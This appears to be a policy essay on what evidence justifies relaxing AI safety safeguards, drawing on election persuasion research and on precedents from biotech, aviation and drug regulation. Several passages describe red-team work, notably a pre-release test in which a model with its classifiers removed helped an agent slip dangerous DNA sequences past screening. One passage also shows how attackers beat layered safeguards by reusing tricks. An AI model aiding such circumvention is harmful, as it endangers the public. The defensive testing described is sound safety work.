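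Something like this happened when OpenAI began to allow images of public figures in 2025. Users immediately made a large number of them, and the few made under the old rule had given little idea of the demand. Most newcomers after a loosening will be the people it was meant to help, so a rise in requests doesn't show that the change was a mistake. Newcomers it wasn't meant to help may take longer to arrive, because they first have to hear that the model is now more useful to them, so a quiet first month is weak evidence about the following year.

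### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of how far to trust old experience, because researchers have both a record from real elections and experiments with newer models. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion as one of its four risk categories. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, dropped it.

OpenAI gave its reasons in one paragraph. It first said that the Model Spec's ban on political manipulation and its own investigations of misuse would stay in place. It believed that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and mentioned its work on standards and state laws for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. Finally, it said that the framework covers only severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands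 of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The framework requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed to meet. Severity seems the most likely, since a manipulated election may kill no one and its harm is hard to express in money. An unnamed researcher quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) found the change reasonable for a different reason, that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical attack.

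OpenAI cited no benign record. Its announcement of the update, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions "lessons from the field" as one source of the whole update but gives no lesson about persuasion. The framework does link to a report on malicious uses that OpenAI had disrupted, but as an illustration of the company's monitoring, and the report is evidence that people were misusing the models. In a footnote, OpenAI also warns against relying too heavily on experience. Past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, it writes, but new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

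So the removal rested on a definition, and critics challenged it on those grounds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models got closer to posing them. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become a Research Category, the group OpenAI created for risks that fail the criteria but need further study, such as nuclear and radiological weapons. His objection seems right, because difficulty measuring a risk is a reason to keep working on the measurement. OpenAI did say it still studies how persuasive its models are, so it may have dropped only the commitment to act on the results.

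The old rating had not been very informative. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticised OpenAI for rating o1 "medium" based mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were. According to earlier research they cite, such impressions rarely match how much a message changes people's minds. This is a good reason to improve the test rather than go without one.

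### The 2024 elections

OpenAI could have cited the track record from the 2024 elections, when roughly two billion people had the chance to vote. Many commentators had predicted a wave of AI disinformation, but researchers found little sign that AI disinformation had changed any result.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of these, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each of the 39 deceptive cases, similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

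Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar conclusion by monitoring published reports of AI use during election campaigns. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on results. Stockwell added that there was little AI-generated disinformation compared with other kinds, and that the people who saw it often already agreed with it. The institute confirmed just 16 viral cases for the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024).

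Both studies depend on cases that somebody noticed and reported. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the WIRED database might be missing many entries, though another list covering a somewhat longer period had only 133. A count of fakes also doesn't measure how many votes they changed. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* argues that there was too little data to conclude that AI had no major effect on elections in 2024. Stockwell found indirect harm that a count would miss, such as voters no longer knowing which material was genuine. In one case, people abused a real candidate online because they believed he was an AI invention.

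Why the year was quiet matters more for the future than the exact number of fakes. The Munich Security Conference said the likely causes were a combination of company and industry rules, sceptical voters and the technology's shortcomings. Those shortcomings disappear as models improve, and companies can drop their rules. Google and OpenAI had stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign, and Anthropic still banned campaign uses. CDT, where Bogen works, interviewed campaign professionals and concluded that company policies had helped prevent abuse in 2024, but that those norms were now breaking down.

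Other explanations should last longer. Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI had less influence on elections than people had thought, partly because mass persuasion is inherently difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people seek out false stories that suit their existing views, so a larger supply mostly competes for the same partisans' attention. If they are right, a better image generator would not change much.

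But nearly all of this evidence concerns fake pictures, recordings and posts that people broadcast to an audience. It is much less relevant to a chatbot that talks to one voter at a time and answers her objections.

### Later experiments on persuasion

Chen and colleagues tested conversations of that kind in two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, participants watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.36 points, and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive than the video.

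They also estimated that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuading one would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they judged that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to one. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with much stronger human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned partner, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or one of several leading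 AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

All the human groups except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control conversations, in points on the 100-point scale.

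| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

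In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

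Chatbots matched campaign advertisements in 2025 and beat champions in 2026, but the two papers' results are only roughly comparable because Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with videos, on American issues and with different instructions to the model. The later paper shows that AI is now very good at this task, but not how much of the improvement happened after the 2024 elections.

### Whether the experiments undermine the removal

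The experiments measure persuasion among people who have already agreed to a long conversation, and most political persuasion fails before that point. If a campaign gets 1 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot moves them by 12.9 points, average support across all voters rises by about 0.13 points. Elite debaters would raise it by about 0.08. If the campaign reached 10 per cent of voters, even the debaters would raise it by 0.83, so reach matters far more than skill. These are points on an attitude scale, and many people whose attitude shifts slightly will still vote the same way.

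AI does make more conversations possible, though. A million 14-minute conversations would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours, while a company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. People have also started talking to chatbots about politics on their own initiative. *How AI is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that millions now use them to find or create election information. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. The obstacle that reassured Chen and colleagues in 2025 is therefore getting smaller, although the general-purpose chatbots people ask about elections may not have been instructed to persuade them.

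None of this refutes OpenAI's stated reason for the removal. In these experiments, attitudes shifted by a few points on a scale and charitable donations rose by pennies. Those effects are far smaller than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in OpenAI's definition of the worst harms. Someone who thinks a stolen election belongs among those harms should object to the definition, but that objection doesn't depend on the experiments.

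The results do weaken other possible reasons for leaving persuasion out. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can measure changes in attitudes and behaviour, though this takes thousands of participants and much longer than an automated test. They also found an AI ability that no human group in their experiments could match, which makes it harder to argue that AI adds nothing new. OpenAI's framework provides for reviewing its categories when the company learns significant new information, and these findings seem to qualify. At the least, they are a good reason to make persuasion a Research Category.

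They are more damaging to the argument that 2024 justifies weak safeguards on persuasion. Experience that year was fairly reassuring about whether cheap fakes would swing elections. But few voters had long conversations with a persuasive AI, so it doesn't show what would happen if a large share of them did.

### When a record carries over

Experience with an earlier model is most useful for harms that depend more on what people want to do than on what the model can do. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause some harm, and the current model enables one of them to succeed. If the next model enables 1 in 20, there will be 50 incidents. Now suppose only two people want to cause the harm, and the current model enables one of them to succeed. That is also one incident, but the next model can't raise the number above two unless more people want to cause the harm.

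Abusive messages are close to the second case. Any chatbot of the past few years can write them, so their number depends mainly on how many people want to send them, and a smarter model should make little difference. Biological weapons are much closer to the first case, because a lack of skill probably stops some people who would otherwise try. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates suggest that election fakes resemble abusive messages. If someone could have made the same fake for a few hundred dollars without AI, difficulty was probably not what kept the number of fakes low.

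For harms that do depend on skill, a record carries over only if the new model is no more capable in the relevant respect. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for test results, under which versions fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained on its answers) from a model that has not reached High ordinarily need no additional safeguards, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in capability. A developer could treat a benign record the same way.

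Any comparison between two models would have to be made separately for each skill. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did about equally well at searching for software flaws, so experience with Opus 5 is a fair guide to how people will use Mythos 5.1 for that. But Mythos 5.1 did much better at building attacks, which makes the same experience a poor guide to how people will use it to build them.

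The users and the remaining safeguards also have to stay the same, because experience with vetted users behind a strict filter is weak evidence about anonymous users without one. The framework partly addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys a model, such as by letting users fine-tune it, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result.

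These conditions are easiest to meet when a developer wants to keep its existing rules for a modest update. They are harder to meet for a loosening, which changes the safeguards and often the users too. The record can still help justify one if the harm depends mainly on motives and the old rule deterred few people. For example, a developer could reasonably use several quiet elections to argue for relaxing its rules on political cartoons, because people could always draw those without AI, but not for letting campaigns run persuasive chatbots that talk to millions of voters.

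## How have other fields relaxed safety rules after a good record?

Regulators of genetic engineering, airliners and medicines have relaxed strict safety rules, each time with better evidence than a lack of accidents. Many US states also repealed their motorcycle helmet laws, mostly without such evidence, and more riders died.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the resulting recombinant DNA in bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from, say, a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and concluded that most of the work could go ahead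 with precautions.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned those precautions into guidelines in June 1976 and made them binding on the institutions it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins. For many others, scientists had to use a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

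Nobody was known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism, but few laboratories had worked with them for long, so this was weak evidence. Biologists therefore tested whether the steps needed for a disaster could happen. When volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it died out within days. Other researchers gave K-12 genes that help related bacteria cause disease, and it remained harmless. In June 1977, specialists reviewed such evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chairman reported a consensus that K-12 could not be turned into an epidemic pathogen. The historian Susan Wright later argued that this summary hid disagreement about whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier gut bacteria.

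The best-known experiment tested the danger under conditions likely to reveal it. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that can infect mice in tiny doses, into *E. coli*. In 1979 they reported that mice fed or injected with the living bacteria did not become infected. Injecting some forms of the cloned DNA did infect mice, though far less readily than the virus itself. The experiment covered only one virus in one kind of host, so it couldn't settle every case, but it was much more informative than a few more years without an accident.

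Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, made the early decisions with advice from a committee. Its members were mainly scientists, who had an interest in looser rules, so the government added members to represent the public as part of the first major relaxation, which took effect in January 1979. By 1982, further revisions had moved most work with K-12 to the lowest level of containment or exempted it from the guidelines.

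In 1982 the NIH committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. Scientists still needed special approval to clone genes for potent toxins, and local biosafety committees still oversaw much of the other work. NIH had relaxed its rules furthest for the bacterium that researchers had tested most.

### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if that one fails too, it has to glide. Since 1936, American rules have limited how far twin-engine aircraft can fly from an airport, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). From 1953, they had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport at the speed they could fly on one engine.

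Engines later became much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine planes from the United States to Europe. In 1977 the FAA allowed these planes to fly 75 minutes from a suitable airport in the Caribbean. It allowed up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes on some flights over the North Pacific.

The FAA tied the larger steps to the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The table combines the limits in the FAA's certification standard, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, with the experience the FAA required of airlines before it rewrote the rules in 2007.

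| Longest diversion to an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience required of the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months of 120-minute operations |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | Existing 180-minute approval (for 207 minutes) |

The world fleet of a given aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before it could qualify. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, about five would occur in that time, so the FAA had failures to count and study. Even if none occurred, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate at 0.012 per 1,000 hours, which is low enough for diversions of up to 180 minutes but not for longer ones.

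Single shutdowns are useful evidence because they are far more common than the double failure that would cause a disaster. An eight-hour flight on two engines uses 16 engine-hours, so at a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, an engine shuts down about once in 3,100 flights. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 52 million. By 2004, airlines worldwide were making just over 1,000 such flights a day. At that pace, a double failure would happen about once every 140 years on average, while a single shutdown would happen about every three days.

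That calculation fails if something affects both engines. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes two twin-engine airliners that ran out of fuel and landed without power, one in 1983 because it had been given too little and the other in 2001 because of a leak. Reliable engines wouldn't have helped in either case, so the FAA never relied on shutdown rates alone. It also required, for example, at least three independent electrical generators and enough capacity to suppress a cargo fire for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

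After approving an aircraft, the FAA kept tracking its shutdown rate as a 12-month rolling average, so a recent decline would show up despite a good earlier record. The FAA could withdraw an approval, but it promised not to do so solely because an airline's rate was high. A fleet of ten aircraft flying ten hours a day would exceed the 0.01 limit for a year after one shutdown, while a fleet of 100 could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below it.

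Airlines and manufacturers also argued about what counted as an engine shutdown, and in many of their comments on the 2007 rule they tried to reduce the number of events counted or soften the consequences. Continental and United objected that the proposed definition could include cases in which the crew had not shut the engine down. A regulator that gave way on such points could end up with a safety record that looked better than it should, as NASA did before Challenger.

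In 2018 the FAA reversed part of the relaxation. Several Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines on Boeing 787s had failed over the previous year, and inspectors had found numerous cracked blades. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) reported the manufacturer's finding that certain blades could vibrate and crack at high thrust. After one engine fails, the crew normally runs the other at high thrust, so the first failure made a second more likely. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported that the limit for affected aircraft fell from 330 minutes to 140. The FAA acted without waiting for public comment and gave operators three days to change their flight manuals. The limit later rose to 180 minutes, according to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*.

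This is a good model of how to loosen a rule, because the FAA was able to tighten it again before any plane had lost both engines. The relaxation may also have improved safety. The FAA had thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but under the programme the rate fell to 0.01 or lower as manufacturers and airlines worked to stay within the limits.

The same 2007 rule extended some of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they flew more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of experience showed such rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that conditions had changed, because airlines were flying more polar routes and the US military had abandoned remote airfields that airlines had relied on for emergencies.

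The FAA also cited a Boeing study of a four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves on a 16-hour route. If the aircraft lost cabin pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it would have to descend to 10,000 feet and would then have too little fuel to reach its destination or return to its starting point. Many safe flights had not tested this risk, because few aircraft lose pressure during that period. But the FAA did accept that the engines on these aircraft were reliable enough, and it exempted the aircraft from the special maintenance programme.

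An aircraft can also qualify without a long record. The FAA created a second route to approval for the Boeing 777. The manufacturer must show that it has corrected the relevant faults of its earlier aircraft, and it must complete demanding tests, including simulated diversions of the maximum length. The FAA treats this testing as at least a partial substitute for experience. Such tests work well for engines because engineers know fairly precisely what an engine will have to endure.

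### The clozapine programme

Clozapine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for schizophrenia that other medicines don't control, but it can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. From its approval in 1989, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a restricted programme. Patients needed blood tests every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and every month after that. Pharmacies were meant to supply the drug only if doctors had reported acceptable results or had chosen to continue treatment despite a low count.

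The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) compared estimates of how many patients taking clozapine develop severe neutropenia within a year. The original label gave 1.3 per cent, research from 1993 gave 0.8 per cent, and a study of military veterans' records gave 0.4 per cent. The FDA concluded that the risk "remains the same", because these rates came from patients who had at least some blood tests and the lower ones might not apply to all Americans.

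Another study matched 16,873 patients starting clozapine with the same number starting olanzapine, a different antipsychotic. In the first six months, hospital stays with neutropenia as the main diagnosis occurred at a rate of 2.21 per 1,000 patient-years for clozapine and 0.18 for olanzapine. This twelvefold difference rests on about a dozen cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 94 times. The danger was clearly real, but the absolute rate was low enough for the FDA to weigh it against the harm of leaving schizophrenia untreated.

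The programme now added less than it once had, because doctors learned about the danger during their training and from standard reference works. The FDA had also chosen to enforce only part of it for about nine years, after technical problems in 2015 and 2021 led the agency to fear that patients would lose access to their medicine.

So the FDA could study a safeguard that was already partly relaxed. Patients should have about four blood tests a month in the first six months of treatment. In insurance claims, the median ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 a month, depending on the study, the period and how researchers defined a new patient. In data from 2020 to 2023, 22 per cent of treatment episodes had no recorded tests in those six months. The FDA still found very few deaths related to neutropenia.

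This is much better evidence than a clean record under full enforcement would have been, but it has some weaknesses. Claims data can miss tests done in hospitals, so patients may have had more tests than the figures show. The study of hospital stays could also have missed patients who died before admission. The FDA acknowledged that it couldn't tell how much the programme contributed to testing.

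The evidence about the burden of the required blood tests was also mixed. In a survey of doctors who prescribed clozapine, 60 per cent reported frequent delays because of the tests, but 68 per cent thought the benefits of requiring them outweighed the drawbacks. The survey left out doctors who had stopped prescribing the drug, or never started, because of the paperwork.

The FDA put the question to a panel of outside advisers in November 2024. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), they voted 14 to 1 that reporting and checking blood tests through the programme was unnecessary for safe use, and 14 to 1 that its compulsory education was also unnecessary. Some expected a few patients to miss tests without the programme, but accepted this because more patients would be able to get the drug. The dissenter on the first vote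 thought the requirements might be useful during the first 18 weeks, when the danger is greatest. This seems a sensible compromise because it would have limited the burden to the period when the requirements could help most, although even a short programme might have discouraged some doctors from prescribing the drug.

On 24 February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the clozapine safety programme, and it formally removed the programme on 13 June (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). The agency kept the warning on the label, added a guide for patients and still advised doctors to test patients' blood as often as before (FDA, 2025), but pharmacies no longer had to check the results.

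The FDA will be able to tell whether this was a mistake, because the harm is common enough to count. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to medicines, cites a review of 13 studies that found severe neutropenia in about 1 per cent of users, with up to 6 per cent of those cases fatal. At those rates, 10,000 new patients would have about 100 cases and up to six deaths. If deaths doubled while the number of cases stayed the same, officials who checked could see the increase in a few years of national data.

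### The repeal of motorcycle helmet laws

By 1975 almost every US state required all motorcyclists to wear helmets, largely because the federal government could withhold highway money from states that didn't. Congress removed that threat in 1976, and more than half the states repealed or weakened their laws within a few years. Supporters of these changes mostly argued that adults should decide for themselves whether to take the risk. This was a change of values, and OpenAI made a similar argument for allowing erotica.

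Watson, Zador and Wilks studied 26 of these states in 1980. They found that after a state changed its law, motorcyclist deaths were typically almost 40 per cent higher than they would have expected from states that had kept theirs.

Florida's experience shows why the choice of denominator matters. In July 2000 the state exempted motorcycle riders aged 21 and over from its helmet law if they had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. Motorcycling was also becoming more popular, so deaths might have risen anyway. Kyrychenko and McCartt (2006) therefore measured deaths per 1,000 riders involved in crashes. This rate rose from about 31 in the two years before the change to about 39 in 2001 and 2002, and they estimated that the old law would have prevented 117 deaths in those two years.

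Florida relaxed its helmet law only for older riders, but a federal evaluation found that deaths among younger riders nearly tripled. Part of that increase probably came from the growing number of riders, but the remaining rule was also hard to enforce because police can't easily judge a passing motorcyclist's age. An AI developer that relaxes a filter only for some users could have a similar problem if it can't reliably tell who they are.

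A year with few deaths under a helmet law could not have shown that the law was unnecessary, because riders were still crashing and helmets were still saving some of them. The repeals also show that people may not act on harm even when it is measured. Louisiana repealed its law in 1999 and restored it in 2004, but Florida never restored its own. Some supporters of repeal may have thought the added freedom was worth the extra deaths. That view is harder to defend when the victims are other people, as they would be in most AI misuse.

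### Accidents and deliberate misuse

Engine failures, drug reactions and road deaths are much easier to measure than most AI misuse. Pilots know when an engine stops, and manufacturers and airlines have to track every case. A blood test will reveal neutropenia, and patients who have it want their doctors to find it. Someone using a chatbot to plan an attack tries to avoid detection, so the number of known cases depends partly on how well attackers hide.

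A cracked turbine blade also doesn't look for the weakest part of the safety system. This undermines the multiplication that works for two engines. Suppose a model has two safeguards, each of which stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests, independently of the other. Only one random request in 10,000 gets past both. But suppose an attacker can tell when a request has passed the first safeguard, and can reuse the trick that worked. He needs about 100 attempts to beat the first and another 100 to beat the second, so roughly 200 attempts may be enough. (These figures are invented.)

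Repairs also last longer against accidents than against deliberate misuse. An engine's remaining faults don't change when engineers correct the cause of a failure, but people who relied on a jailbreak have a reason to find another when a developer blocks it.

Some AI harms, though, are similar to drug reactions. A distressed person who gets a harmful answer from ChatGPT usually isn't trying to defeat a safeguard, and there are enough such conversations to count. The clozapine decision is therefore a decent model for relaxing mental-health restrictions. OpenAI could relax a rule for some users, measure how often the model's answers make matters worse, and compare that with the harm of withholding useful help. This would be harder than the FDA's task because no blood test can show that a conversation has harmed someone.

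Recombinant DNA research is the closest precedent for catastrophic misuse of AI. Scientists feared a disaster that had never happened, and they couldn't wait for enough disasters to estimate a rate. They identified the steps that would have to lead to one and tested them under conditions that made the harm more likely. An AI developer can do something similar by testing whether novices with access to a model make more progress than people without it on the difficult stages of a harmless task that resembles weapons work. If they don't, that is much better evidence for loosening safeguards than a year without an attack.

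The comparison is limited because AI developers replace their models every few months, so a reassuring result soon becomes out of date. Biologists could test the E. coli strain K-12 and then keep using it.

The NIH guidelines dealt with accidents. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological warfare off the agenda, and the later experiments didn't show what a government might do with the technique on purpose. In the 1970s, while American laboratories were building a good safety record, the Soviet Union set up a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat, which used genetic engineering to try to make pathogens more dangerous. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The American guidelines could not have stopped Biopreparat, and relaxing them was probably still right. But anyone who took the lack of accidents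 as evidence that nobody was misusing the technology would have been wrong for about fifteen years.

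## What evidence could justify loosening an AI safeguard?

Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after testing whether the steps leading to a disaster could happen. An AI developer worried about a rare but grave misuse, such as a biological attack, can also seek stronger evidence than a period without incidents. The table lists the main kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, and the most that each could justify if the results were good.

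| Evidence | The most it could justify for a grave harm |
|---|---|
| A clean record alone | Reviewing the safeguard |
| A clean record with a measured detection rate | A small trial of a looser rule |
| An expert audit of what the filter blocks | Releasing topics that experts agree are harmless |
| Attack tests of a replacement safeguard | Swapping the old safeguard for the new one |
| Controlled trials of uplift with safeguards off | Lowering the model's risk rating for the kind of user tested |
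| Proof that another barrier now stops the harm | Removing the safeguard for as long as that barrier holds |

These kinds of evidence are ordered by how much the developer has to guess about attackers. To learn much from a clean record, the developer has to know whether anyone tried to get past the safeguard and whether anyone would have noticed. In an attack test, the developer supplies the attackers. An uplift trial measures whether getting past the safeguard would help attackers, and even if it would, another barrier could stop them. Quality also matters, so a careful audit is stronger evidence than a trial with unrealistic tasks.

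### Records and audits

A clean record is enough reason to review a safeguard, because a review has few downsides. If the safeguard is meant to prevent a grave harm, a clean record can't justify much more than a review, because a year without incidents barely changes the estimated probability of that harm.

The record becomes more useful once the developer has measured how much its monitoring catches. Suppose the developer plants test requests and finds that monitoring catches 30 per cent of dangerous answers of some kind, and it catches no real ones in a year. By the rule of three, the upper bound on real ones is 3 ÷ 0.3, or ten that year. On a large service, ten deceptive pictures a year would hardly matter, but ten detailed answers about weapons might. Because the bound comes from a year under the old rule, it could support a small trial of a looser rule with the monitoring left on, but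 not a change for everybody.

In an expert audit, specialists read a sample of the blocked requests and judge which were dangerous. They will quickly agree about blood tests but find it harder to agree about questions close to dangerous topics, where Marshall and colleagues found most of the wrong refusals. An audit should therefore concentrate on those questions, and the developer should keep blocking whatever the experts can't agree on.

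Reading blocked requests doesn't reveal how well a looser filter would catch dangerous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that refusal rates for routine and dangerous tasks rose and fell together across models, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). So the models differed much more in how strict they were than in how well they told the two apart. A developer who only makes such a filter less strict will release dangerous requests along with harmless ones.

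An audit should also measure how much the blocking hinders legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares that model with Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6, a small gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But the test may contain little of the biology that the filter covers, and the effect on a virologist's work could be much larger.

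### Testing each layer separately

To justify replacing a safeguard, a developer has to attack the new one at least as hard as it attacked the old one. OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work on its new models, and it also runs new automated attacks. Repeating old attacks takes little effort and can reveal that a known weakness has returned, but only new attacks can find a weakness nobody knew about.

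A test of the whole system can miss a failing layer if another layer blocks what the failing one lets through. SecureBio found an example shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards removed. In one test, SecureBio asked an AI agent to get dangerous sequences past the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

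With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, the model's trained refusals were the only remaining safeguard. Earlier models had refused every request in this test under those conditions, but the first version of GPT-6.2 refused only 2.1 per cent. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio thought the same help could work for a dangerous sequence.

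SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one without classifiers refused every request. In the versions with full safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout.

Ordinary users could therefore have gone for years without exposing this weakness. If OpenAI had released the first version and relaxed the classifiers after a year without incidents, believing the model would still refuse, it would have removed the only layer that worked on this task. SecureBio points out that attackers may get around classifiers and that developers may switch them off for trusted users, so the model's own refusals have to work without them.

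A score of 100 per cent on the test that exposed the problem shows that OpenAI fixed that behaviour, but the model may still be too willing to help with some other dangerous task that nobody tested. SecureBio's work is good evidence for keeping several layers of safeguards. It would support loosening one layer only if the others had passed a wide range of tests without it.

### A trial with 153 novices

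Attack tests measure whether people can get past a safeguard, but not how much doing so would help them. Measuring that takes a controlled trial with the safeguards off.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless versions of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

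The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could therefore have cut novices' chances by three-quarters, more than doubled them, or had an effect anywhere in between.

People with models did better on most other measures. For example, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without models. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the people with models. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, again with a wide interval (0.74 to 2.62).

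The trial found no significant difference between people with and without models, but that is a poor reason to loosen a safeguard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. So few people finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fair to ask for a significant result from someone who wants to show that a model helps. A developer that wants to remove a safeguard instead has to show that the upper bound on the model's effect is low enough to accept.

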